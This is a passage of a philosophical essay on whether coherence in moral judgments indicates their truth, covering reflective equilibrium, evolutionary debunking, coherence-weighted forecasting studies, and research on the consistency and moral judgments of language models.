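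1. If there is no relation, then selection pushed our moral judgments in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if many of them turned out to be true.
2. If there is a relation, then presumably our ancestors did better *because* they could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children whether or not it is good to care for them, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

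Street doesn't think moral realists can answer her argument by appealing to reflection, because people can assess one moral judgment only by relying on others, and natural selection has influenced those too.

David Enoch replies that survival very plausibly is good, and pain bad. Selection led us to value things that help us survive, so it led us in roughly the right direction, even though moral truths never caused anything. Kauppinen and Hirvelä endorse this reply and add that nobody can say selection has pushed our judgments away from the truth without assuming something about what the truth is.

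Enoch describes how evolved beliefs could be mostly true without a long series of lucky accidents. But creatures with very different moral beliefs could give the same account. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could argue that the survival of the hive is plainly good and that selection had therefore moved their moral beliefs roughly toward the truth. Enoch can say that she would be mistaken and we are not, and he may be right. His reply shows that someone who already trusts her moral beliefs needn't give them up when she learns where they came from.

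Evolved intuitions aren't evidence, because we would expect creatures like us to value survival whether or not survival is good. Coherence among these intuitions doesn't make them evidence. Love of family, loyalty to friends and gratitude for favours go together well, but all probably helped our ancestors to reproduce, so we would expect them to go together anyway.

Natural selection doesn't explain all moral beliefs equally well. Many people think that the suffering of distant strangers matters as much as that of their neighbours, a belief unlikely to have helped their ancestors leave more descendants. Such beliefs might be a by-product of sympathy that evolved for smaller groups, or they might come from reasoning that responds to moral facts. Kauppinen and Hirvelä doubt that evolution alone can justify scepticism about all moral intuitions, which seems sensible. But the realist still has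 no estimate of how credible any of these intuitions are.

### What if the starting points are terrible?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) criticises reflective equilibrium from a realist point of view. They accept that two people could follow the method perfectly and end up with very different moral beliefs, but they don't think this is its flaw. If moral facts are independent of us, no method can guarantee that we will find them. The mere possibility that a method will lead someone astray is therefore no objection to it, just as the possibility of optical illusions is no objection to using our eyes.

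Kelly and McGrath object that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and end up with unreasonable beliefs. They imagine a person whose considered judgments include the belief that he ought to kill people at random. Rawls's filters wouldn't exclude this belief, because he could hold it calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method accepts too many starting points. We could require the starting judgments to be reasonable, but then much of the justification would come from whatever made them reasonable before the method was applied.

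Yuri Cath replies that one terrible judgment wouldn't survive the process, because it would conflict with all the others. The killer would need a whole collection of bad moral beliefs, and probably bad background theories as well. Cath thinks such a person might be very wrong without being unreasonable. This is a good defence of the method as a guide to responsible thinking, but a realist wants to avoid being very wrong, reasonably or not. She can still take from Cath's reply that the method tends to correct isolated mistakes, but it offers much less protection to someone whose mistakes support one another, like the ideally coherent Caligula.

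### Reflective equilibrium without coherentism

Beisbart and Brun think critics have been too quick to assume that reflective equilibrium is a form of coherentism. In their version, a person's final position has to meet four conditions. It must be coherent, internally and with background theories. It must do justice to goals such as simplicity and wide scope. It must respect the commitments she put in, at least enough that she hasn't changed the subject. And some of its commitments must have credibility that doesn't come from their fit with the rest. The last condition makes the view a kind of weak foundationalism.

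Brandt asked where that credibility comes from. Beisbart and Brun don't think a general theory of justification has to explain this. In their view, theories of perception, memory and intuition should explain which commitments are credible, and people should include those theories among their background beliefs. They also think it plausible that a normal person can tell reasonably well which of her commitments are credible, and point out that everyone except a sceptic has to assume something similar.

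The assumption is easy to support for memory, which people can check in other ways, but making it for ethics comes close to assuming what Brandt denied. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, quotes Daniels's admission that it "would be good" to have credentials for the reliability of considered judgments. Cloos tries to provide those credentials through stricter tests for genuine moral intuitions, but these tests are as hard to check as Rawls's filters.

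Beisbart and Brun also assume that coherence can raise weak credibility to the level that justification requires. They respond to the complaint that reflective equilibrium doesn't lead to truth by giving it a different aim, which is to *understand* a subject by means of a theory. This can involve trade-offs, such as choosing a less accurate moral principle because it is easier to apply. That aim is respectable, but the realist was interested in coherence because it might lead to truth.

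### Intuitions with a common source

If a realist establishes that moral intuitions have some credibility, she still needs them to be independent enough for coherence to count. Even a small chance that they are not can matter a great deal.

For example, suppose ten people share the intuition that an act is wrong. Like the witnesses who accused Smith, each would have this intuition with probability 0.6 if the act were wrong and 0.3 if it were not. The prior probability that the act is wrong is 0.1. Suppose also that there is some chance that all ten got the intuition from a single source, such as a shared religion, which is as reliable as one of them would be alone.

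| Chance of a single source | Probability that the act is wrong, given that all ten agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.18 |

One person's intuition would raise the probability to 0.18, so if there is a 10% chance that all ten intuitions have a single source, the other nine people add almost nothing. The drop is so steep because, even if the act were wrong, ten independent people would all have this intuition only 0.6% of the time. People with a single source always agree, so when all ten agree, we should suspect a single source.

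The effect is smaller for intuitions that almost everyone would have if they were true. Suppose each person has a 0.98 probability of having the intuition if the act is wrong and a 0.49 probability if it is not. Then a 1% chance that the intuitions have a single source lowers the final probability that the act is wrong only to 0.94, and a 10% chance lowers it to 0.65. But the chance that people from the same culture have a common source for their moral intuitions is surely much higher than 10%.

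Agreement is better evidence when people reach it from different traditions, or against their own interests and upbringing, as when a slaveholder's daughter comes to think slavery wrong. Knight's advice to look at what people in other societies believe is therefore useful, since someone who follows it may discover which of her opinions are local. But it can't remove every common source, because all human beings share an evolutionary history. If Street is right about the influence of that history, even an intuition found in every culture could come from a single source.

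A single person's intuitions are probably less independent still. They come from one temperament and one upbringing, they influence each other, and the person's theories influence them too. Beisbart and Brun allow people to start from commitments that they inferred from a theory they adopted earlier. After twenty years as a utilitarian, a woman may find it obvious that she should break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good. If she then cites this intuition as support for utilitarianism, she is using the theory as evidence for itself.

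Intuitions that go against a person's theory don't have this problem. Beisbart and Brun would leave out a "recalcitrant" intuition, one that persists although the person thinks it false, because she isn't committed to it. A realist looking for evidence should keep it. If the utilitarian still recoils from killing one patient to save five others with his organs, her reaction can't have come from utilitarianism.

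### Witnesses who confer

Someone who reaches reflective equilibrium has revised her judgments and principles until they agree, so their agreement seems to be no better evidence of their truth than agreement among witnesses who met before a trial to agree on a story.

A defender can reply that the evidence lies in how well the judgments fitted *before* anyone revised them. If a detective took notes on what each witness said before they met, the notes are as good as they ever were. Suppose a woman considers ten cases, and a principle agrees with her judgment in eight of them. Suppose too that each of her judgments has an 80% chance of agreeing with the principle if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio of her original judgments is

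$$\frac{0.8^8\times0.2^2}{0.5^{10}}\approx 6.9.$$

If she reverses the other two judgments and then counts all ten in favour of the principle, she will get a ratio of about 110, which is far too high.

She may still be right to reverse the two judgments that conflict with the principle. If the principle started out with a probability of 50%, her original judgments raise it to 87%, and if it is true, those two judgments are false. So reversing them will probably make her moral beliefs more accurate. Critics who compare reflective equilibrium to witnesses conferring are right that the resulting agreement adds nothing to the case for the principle, but they overlook this benefit.

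The defence assumes that she can tell how well her judgments fitted to begin with. But she has been adjusting her moral opinions to one another since childhood, long before she started doing philosophy, and has no record of the changes. She may also have chosen the principle because it fitted her judgments. Suppose she tries twenty false principles, each with a 50% chance of agreeing with any given judgment. If the agreements are all independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one principle will fit eight or more of her ten judgments by luck. She could guard against this by testing the principle on new cases, and by writing down her judgment of each case before she works out what the principle implies.

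### The independence constraint

Daniels hoped background theories would add a different kind of support, so he required them to rest partly on separate judgments. Philosophers call this requirement the *independence constraint*.

D. W. Haslett objected that people could meet the constraint artificially, by leaving out some of their moral judgments when they first fit principles to judgments and using them later to support a background theory. Knight replies that the constraint exists only to prevent double-counting. If a judgment with a likelihood ratio of 2 supported a principle directly and then again through a background theory, it would seem to have a ratio of 4. Someone who holds judgments back in the way Haslett describes counts each one only once, so she hasn't defeated the constraint's purpose.

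Knight's reply succeeds, but it also shows that the constraint ensures only that the two sets of judgments are different, not that they are independent in the sense that matters for probability. Rawls, for example, relied on the view that persons are fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one doesn't make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought that the boundaries between persons were less deep, which makes utilitarianism more attractive. A belief about the nature of persons is different from the judgment that it is wrong to take one patient's organs to save five, but someone may find both obvious because they grew up in a society that prizes individual rights.

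### Simulated equilibria

In recent years philosophers have begun to study reflective equilibrium with computer models, which at least force them to say exactly what the method is. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a person by a set of commitments and a theory. The commitments are sentences she accepts, the theory is a set of principles, and a fixed list of arguments determines which sentences follow from which. According to DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a project page on the model, each person tries to balance three aims. *Account* is how well the theory fits her current commitments, *systematicity* is how much the theory implies with few principles, and *faithfulness* is how well she has preserved her initial commitments. The model combines them in a weighted score:

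$$Z=\alpha_A A+\alpha_S S+\alpha_F F$$

The simulated person first chooses the theory that scores best with her present commitments. She then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score best with it. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. She always stops eventually, because no step lowers the score and the number of combinations is finite. The simulations support the claim that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments.

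But "improve" here can't mean that more of the commitments are true, because the score doesn't depend on which sentences are true. Suppose the model contains a principle of kindness, a principle of cruelty and five cases on which they give opposite verdicts, and that account has more weight than faithfulness. Someone who starts with four kind judgments and one cruel one will adopt the principle of kindness and reverse the cruel judgment. Someone who starts with four cruel judgments and one kind one will adopt the principle of cruelty and reverse the kind judgment, with the same score as the first person at every step.

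Researchers later used simulations to test whether people who start from different commitments end up agreeing. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used a formal model of this kind and found that the process increases agreement but doesn't lead everyone to a single result. He concludes that several different positions can be justified. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model that guarantees every individual reaches an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

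A realist could not tell from either result whether the simulated people had got closer to the truth. If they disagree at the end, at most one of their positions can be wholly true. If they agree more than at the start, the method may be the cause. When two people with different commitments move towards the same theory because it is simple, their agreement is evidence for the theory only if simplicity is a guide to moral truth.

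A modeller could measure truth directly by deciding which moral sentences are true, making the simulated people's initial commitments depend on them to some degree, and counting people's true commitments before and after the process. The result would depend heavily on how reliable and independent she made the initial commitments, and nobody knows what figures would be realistic for human moral judgment.

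## Where answers can be checked, are more consistent judges more accurate?

Nobody can count how many of a person's moral beliefs are true, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check them against. Psychologists can check people's beliefs about history or medicine, and computer scientists can check the answers of language models, programs such as GPT-4 that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. If more consistent judges are more accurate in these fields, a moral realist might hope that the same is true in ethics. Nearly all of this research concerns logical consistency or probabilistic coherence, and very little concerns mutual support.

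### Weighting people by their coherence

Suppose a student is 70% confident that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 40% confident that it was Buzz Aldrin, and 80% confident that it was one or the other. Her answers break the laws of probability, because the first two figures should add up to the third. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) used mistakes like this to decide how much weight to give each person when averaging a group's opinions.

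They first moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent ones, which for this student are 60%, 30% and 90%. This step brings the small gain in accuracy that anyone can be sure of, whatever the truth is. They then gave less weight to people whose answers had moved further. One formula that researchers have used for the weight is

$$w=e^{-\beta d}$$

where *d* is the distance the answers moved and *β* sets how harshly to treat incoherence. The student's answers moved by 0.17. If *β* is 10, she gets a weight of 0.18, while someone whose answers were coherent from the start gets a weight of 1. Suppose a second student is certain that it was Armstrong, and answers 100%, 0% and 100%. A simple average of their corrected answers makes Armstrong 80% likely, and the weighted average makes him 94% likely.

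In the experiments, 58 psychology students answered questions like these on 60 topics. Karvetski and colleagues scored accuracy by squared error and found that their method improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data to find out how much of the gain came from the weights. They corrected everyone's answers first, then drew students at random to form simulated groups of up to 100, and measured the average gap between the group's probability and the truth. Weighting by coherence reduced this gap by up to 21.4%, though that is the best result from many combinations of formula and group size, and it rests on only 58 people. In a much larger study, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) applied the method to nearly half a million estimates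 that about 16,000 people made about events related to the 2008 US presidential election, and the weights significantly improved accuracy.

A student who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100%. These figures are coherent even if she has never heard of the rule, so coherence can be a sign that a person knows the answer.

The sign was clearer when coherence was harder to achieve. About half the students saw the related questions one after another. The others answered one question from every topic before they came to the next question on any of them, so those who were guessing had to remember a guess from 60 questions earlier. Weighting by coherence worked better for this second group. For example, suppose that 20% of students know the answer and are always coherent. If only 10% of the others manage to be coherent, then a coherent student has a 71% chance of knowing the answer:

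$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.1}\approx 0.71$$

If the questions come together, and 60% of those who don't know are coherent anyway, the figure is only 29%.

The method goes wrong when people are coherent for some reason other than knowing the answer. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first answers 0%, 100% and 100%, which is perfectly coherent. If she replaces the student who knew the answer, the weighted average gives Armstrong a probability of only 9%, compared with 30% for the simple average. Collins and colleagues found that the harshest weights usually improved accuracy but occasionally reduced it a lot in this way.

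They also tried weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics. This helped only slightly when the related questions were far apart, and hardly at all when the questions were together. So a student's coherence about the moon landing was a sign that she knew about it, but not much of a guide to whether to trust her on other topics.

### When the question contains the answer

Coherence matters more directly when people have all the information they need and only have to combine it correctly. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people read about a fictional island with two species of turtle that look the same. Some participants learned how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene. They then estimated, among other things, how likely a turtle with the gene was to belong to one of the species. Bayes's theorem gives the exact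 answer, so anyone who follows it will be both coherent and right. Weighting people's estimates by their coherence reduced the average error by up to 38.0%, and coherence on one set of estimates was a useful guide to accuracy on the other.

Four participants answered 50% to everything, which distorted some of the results. Their answers counted as coherent, although they were wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. When the weights penalized incoherence most heavily, simulated groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because the larger groups were more likely to include one of these four participants.

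Fifty British intelligence analysts did worse on a similar problem. They had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 154% on average for the half of the analysts who worked as they liked, and 177% for the half who used a standard technique for weighing hypotheses. The analysts' figures were wrong by 23 percentage points on average, and moving them to the nearest coherent figures reduced this error to 15 points.

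When the experimenters made the same correction to random numbers, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, so the analysts' improvement is weaker evidence than it may seem that coherence brings people closer to the truth. Numbers that add up to far more than 100% are too high on the whole, so lowering them helps even if whoever produced them knows nothing. On the experimenters' calculation, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by only 13.5 points on average, which is better than the analysts did after the correction. Weighting the analysts by their coherence did slightly worse than a simple average of their corrected answers, perhaps because the correction had already removed the errors that weighting could have reduced.

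### Consistent economists and superforecasters

Averaging a group's opinions is a special task, and a realist is more likely to want to know whether consistent *people* have more accurate beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested this with 133 men, nearly all economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They asked about a common screening test for prostate cancer. To measure consistency, they asked how likely a man with cancer is to test positive, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have cancer. Bayes's theorem fixes the ratio between these two figures, given how common cancer and positive results are. For instance, if 3% of men had cancer and 6% tested positive, the second figure would have to be half the first.

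They measured accuracy by comparing the men's estimates of the lifetime risks of getting prostate cancer and dying from it with published figures. On average, the men put these risks at 27% and 6%, while the published figures were about 18% and 3%. Men with consistent beliefs were no more accurate than the others, and if anything slightly less so.

One reason may be that it was easy to be consistent without knowing much. In the example with the ratio of one half, answers of 80% and 40% pass the test, but so do 20% and 10%. The study also measured consistency on one pair of beliefs and accuracy on another, and the quiz results suggest we shouldn't expect much of a link in that case. Berg and colleagues calculated that they had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third, but the same method gives only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. The study is therefore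 good evidence against a strong link, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) reviewed research on whether incoherence does people any practical harm. They found 1,036 articles related to one kind of inconsistency, in which people choose one lottery ticket over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four tested whether people lost anything by it, and the people who lost money mostly learned to stop. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one new example deserved a closer look.

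They admit that a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful isn't evidence that it's harmless, since most researchers seem never to have looked. They also give an example of how little coherence guarantees. Someone who is 99% confident that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and 1% confident that it does is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% confident that it does and 1% confident that it doesn't is incoherent but much closer to the truth. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first, and the resulting delay in treatment is thought to have caused about 330,000 deaths.

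More encouraging evidence for the realist comes from *superforecasters*, the most accurate 2% of the thousands of people who entered a series of tournaments for predicting world events. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on two sets of laboratory tasks; 173 superforecasters did the first set and 67 did the second. The tasks tested whether people chose useful evidence, whether they could apply Bayes's theorem, and whether they gave a phrase such as "likely" a similar meaning from one prediction to the next. The superforecasters did as well as the other groups on some tasks and better on others.

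So people who are very good at predicting events tend to be more coherent. But superforecasters are also more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, and these qualities could explain both their accuracy and their coherence. If so, an ordinary forecaster wouldn't become a superforecaster just by making his predictions coherent. Mellers and colleagues note that most earlier studies had found only weak connections between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues think that some of those studies were too small to detect stronger ones.

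### Language models that contradict themselves

Computer scientists became interested in consistency because they expected to need to test AI systems on questions that people can't answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, pointed out that a contradiction reveals a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. A chess engine that could beat every human player still gave opposite evaluations of two effectively identical positions. GPT-4, which has since been overtaken, predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, although a record can't get worse. These results show that the systems made errors, but not how many.

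In a third example, a system that made bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record. This looks like an obvious mistake. The other examples were mistakes of logic, but this one conflicts with a principle about how courts ought to treat people, that a worse record shouldn't help a defendant get bail.

In forecasting, researchers can wait and see who was right. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether the probabilities that language models gave to future events obeyed rules like the following, where *F* is the model's forecast:

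| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | *F*(*P*) + *F*(not *P*) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | *F*(*P*) = *F*(*Q*) if *P* and *Q* mean the same |
| Consequence | *F*(*P*) ≤ *F*(*Q*) if *P* implies *Q* |
| And/or | *F*(*P*) + *F*(*Q*) = *F*(*P* or *Q*) + *F*(*P* and *Q*) |

They found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. As with the superforecasters, this may be because some models are better at everything, so making a given model more consistent might not make it more accurate.

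A model that answered 50% to every question would pass all four of these checks. It would fail the checks on conditional probabilities that Paleka and colleagues also used. If *P* has a probability of 50%, and *Q* would have a probability of 50% if *P* were true, then the probability of both is 25%, but the model would answer 50%. More varied checks are harder to pass without knowing anything, but someone who is confident and wrong can still pass them all.

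### Looking for truth with consistency alone

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find the truth without an answer key. They worked with the *activations* of language models, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. They then searched for a pattern in the activations that would give the two statements probabilities adding up to 1, as a statement and its negation should. Since 50% for both would satisfy this rule, they also required the pattern to give one statement a much higher probability than the other.

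They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, and used the correct answers only to score the results. On average, it was 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, and it remained accurate when a prompt led the models to give wrong answers. At the time, this suggested that a computer could recover truths from consistency alone.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the same condition. Their proof works with any property that some of the questions have, such as mentioning an animal. If a question has the property, "yes" gets a probability of 1 and "no" gets 0. If it doesn't, the probabilities are reversed. They always add up to 1, and one answer is always certain, so a pattern that only detects animals satisfies the condition perfectly.

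There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and all of them meet the condition equally well. One set of answers is entirely correct, and another is entirely wrong. This is the alternative systems objection again, except that here we can count the rival systems.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which such methods picked out another prominent feature of the text instead of the truth. Burns and colleagues' method probably worked as well as it did because truth happened to be prominent in the activations for their questions. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that later methods would have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from what a character it is imitating would say.

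A more recent method uses a richer kind of coherence. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a model that has learned to predict text but has had no training on the task in question. The version of their method for large sets of questions works roughly as follows:

1. The model gives every item a label, such as "true" or "false".
2. The program removes contradictions, for example if the model has accepted two different answers to the same sum.
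3. It divides the items into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the labels in all the *other* parts, and uses that copy to relabel the part it left out.
4. It removes any new contradictions, trains the model on the new labels, and repeats the process.

The aim is a set of labels that predict one another. This is close to C. I. Lewis's definition of coherence, so the method tests mutual support better than anything above.

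According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched the accuracy of models trained on correct answers. That result is much harder to dismiss than a gain of 4%. But the paper's explanation of it should make a realist cautious. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, which is the probability that the original model assigns to all of them together. This is much like the prior joint probability, which isn't a plausible measure of coherence.

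If that explanation is right, the method works because the model starts with good probabilities. It learned them from an enormous amount of text by people who mostly knew basic arithmetic and geography. The paper therefore describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised, although the coherence step itself uses no correct answers. A model trained on text full of false arithmetic could follow the same procedure and end up with false answers that predicted one another very well.

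### Would the same be true of moral judgments?

The quiz results suggest that coherence is a good sign of knowledge under three conditions. Some people must know the answer, those who don't must seldom be coherent, and it must be rare for people to be both coherent and confidently wrong. All three conditions seem to have held fairly well when related quiz questions were far apart. The second held less well when related questions were together, and it may have failed for the economists, who could be consistent without knowing the risks. It also failed for the people who answered 50% to every question about turtles.

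Moral reflection makes the second condition very hard to meet, because people who reflect adjust their answers until they fit together. Suppose that 20% of people know the moral truth and are all coherent, and that after enough reflection 95% of the others are coherent too. Learning that someone is coherent then raises the probability that she knows the truth only from 20% to 21%.

A psychologist could partly get around this by asking people related moral questions weeks apart, before they have had a chance to reconcile their answers. This would make it harder to be coherent by effort alone. But a man who thinks that whatever the law permits is right could still answer consistently without much thought, like the people who answered 50% throughout. Caligula would also answer consistently, since his principle is simple and he always remembers it.

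Nobody knows whether the third condition holds in ethics. Few people are certain that Aldrin was the first man on the moon, and researchers can count them because the right answer can be looked up. If as many people hold a coherent but false view of a moral question as hold a coherent and true one, coherence does not help show which view is true. Among slaveholders, those with the most elaborate defence of slavery may well have had the most coherent opinions about it.

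Participants in the turtle experiments had the correct figures printed in front of them, so they could reach the right answer just by reasoning correctly. Someone who starts from true moral principles and accurate facts is in the same position, and she will make fewer mistakes if she avoids contradictions. But the realist is still trying to find out which principles are true, so the experiments are a weaker model for ethics than they might seem.

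It can also be unclear what counts as inconsistent. Suppose a woman thinks it wrong to kill one patient so that his organs can save five others, but right to divert a flood from five houses towards one. She is inconsistent only if no difference between the two cases matters morally. We need a moral judgment to decide that, as with the bail decision, but only arithmetic to see that 70% and 40% don't add up to 80%.

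A realist could test indirectly whether coherent moral beliefs are more likely to be true. Many moral disputes depend partly on checkable facts, such as how hens in cages behave or whether harsher sentences reduce crime. She could find out whether people with more coherent moral views are also more accurate about these facts. A positive result would be mildly encouraging, but general intelligence could explain it, as it could for the superforecasters. The test would also work only if coherence on one subject indicated accuracy on another, and Collins and colleagues found little evidence of that even between quiz topics.

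## Does greater consistency make an AI system a more accurate moral judge?

It is much easier to check whether a language model's moral judgments contradict one another than whether they are true. A realist may therefore hope to use consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, the share of a system's moral judgments that are true. She would claim that if we learn one AI system is more consistent than another, we should become more confident that it is also more accurate.

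By Bayes's theorem, greater consistency is evidence of greater accuracy only if more accurate systems tend to be more consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of accurate systems and 30% of inaccurate ones pass the same consistency test. Passing then doubles the odds that a system is accurate. If half of all systems are accurate, one that passes has a 67% chance of being accurate, and one that fails has a 36% chance.

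Suppose that developers train all their systems to pass the consistency test, and 90% of both accurate and inaccurate systems do. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so passing doesn't change the odds that a system is accurate. Often we won't know whether developers trained their systems this way. If there is an even chance that they did, an accurate system has a 75% chance of passing and an inaccurate one has a 60% chance, so the ratio is 1.25.

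Failing a consistency test can be informative even when passing is not. If 99% of accurate systems and 97% of inaccurate ones pass, passing barely changes the odds that a system is accurate, but failing divides those odds by three.

Why would accurate systems be more consistent in the first place? Suppose someone asks a system each yes-or-no moral question twice, in different words, and each answer independently has a probability *a* of being right. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

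$$a^2+(1-a)^2.$$

A system that is right 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time does so only 58% of the time. But a system that is right 10% of the time also agrees with itself 82% of the time. This kind of consistency shows how far a system is from guessing, but not whether it is right more often than wrong. The realist needs some other reason to think that most systems are.

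*Making* a system more consistent is different from learning that it is already consistent. Suppose a developer asks each question in three wordings and trains the system to give the majority answer every time. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the majority answer has a 78% chance. If each has a 40% chance, the majority answer has only a 35% chance. So this training makes the system more accurate on questions where it already tended to be right, and less accurate on the others.

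### Rival explanations of a consistent judge

A system's moral judgments might be consistent because they respond to moral facts, but there are at least three other explanations. The developers may have trained it to be consistent, as Wen and colleagues did when they trained models on labels that predict one another. It may have learned from the ratings of one group of people who mostly agree. Or it may apply a simple rule, such as condemning whatever the law forbids.

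| Explanation | What we might expect to see |
|---|---|
| The system responds to moral facts | Consistency on new kinds of check, and on questions where its raters were wrong |
| Its developers trained it for consistency | More contradictions on kinds of check that the training didn't cover |
| It learned one group's ratings | Agreement with that group even where other groups disagree |
| It applies a simple rule | The same verdict when someone changes a detail that most people think matters |

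A tester could look for signs of the last three explanations, but the first is much harder to check for because she would have to know where the raters were wrong.

If rival explanations are common enough, consistency can even be evidence against the realist's preferred explanation, that the system responds to moral facts. Suppose the four explanations are equally likely, and the systems they describe pass a consistency test 60%, 90%, 60% and 100% of the time, respectively. Learning that a system passed then lowers the probability that it responds to moral facts from 25% to 19%.

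None of the rival explanations for the system's consistency implies that it is inaccurate. If the raters are wise, a system that learned their ratings will often be right. But then we should trust it because of what we know about the raters. Its consistency adds little, because a system that learned the ratings of the ideally coherent Caligula would be just as consistent.

Some evidence indicates that the structure in models' moral judgments comes from *pre-training*, when a language model learns to predict text. Developers usually train the model further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of 14 models, some with this further training and some without it. They found distinct patterns for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, arranged much as people's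 judgments are. This structure came from pre-training, and the later training changed parts of it. So a model can acquire an organised set of moral concepts just by learning how people write about morality, and presumably would do so whether or not those people were right.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. They classified more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86% of the answers were in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, and each model's stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues suggest that later training rewards models for sounding principled, and call the result "moral ventriloquism".

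This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The type of later training made no statistically significant difference in the study's own analysis, and another language model did the classifying. The study also measures the style of a model's reasons rather than whether its verdicts are consistent. A person who always argues from rights would also have a steady style and might be correct.

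### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured several properties of models' moral judgments under the names consistency, coherence or alignment, but none of these properties is moral truth. They include whether answers contradict each other, whether choices fit a ranking, whether details of a case change the verdict, and whether models agree with people.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in AI models' answers to four moral scenarios. In one scenario, a woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the language of duties, three in the language of consequences and three in the language of virtues. They gave all 36 prompts to three small models that anyone can download. People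 and AI agents then translated the answers into logical formulas, and the researchers compared the three answers in each set in pairs.

Contradiction rates ranged from zero to 78%. The highest rate, seven of nine pairs of answers, came from the dementia scenario with the prompts about duty. Across the whole study, 19 of the 108 pairs (about 18%) counted as contradictory.

Some of these contradictions are doubtful. One prompt describes lying to the mother as violating a universal duty, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above protecting her. Both include the question "Is this morally correct?" Since the acts are opposites, a consistent judge should often give different answers. In one example the researchers work through, one answer makes the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers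 treat this as a conflict because the two standards aren't identical, but a sensible person could accept both.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested more precisely whether a model's judgments are consistent enough to fit a ranking. No ranking fits if a model rates disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than cruelty, and cruelty worse than disloyalty. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity, and they presented every pair to each model in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model.

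In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. If a coin toss settled each pair, about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. But only eight sets fitted one when Wasson and colleagues required the model to be at least 90% likely to choose in line with it.

The rankings also depended on which description came first. When the researchers swapped the order, the ranking changed or disappeared in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the ranking for the model Grok was almost completely reversed. A tendency to favour one position on the page could cause this. Such a simple rule has nothing to do with morality, but it could produce a perfect ranking if the pairs happened to come in a suitable order.

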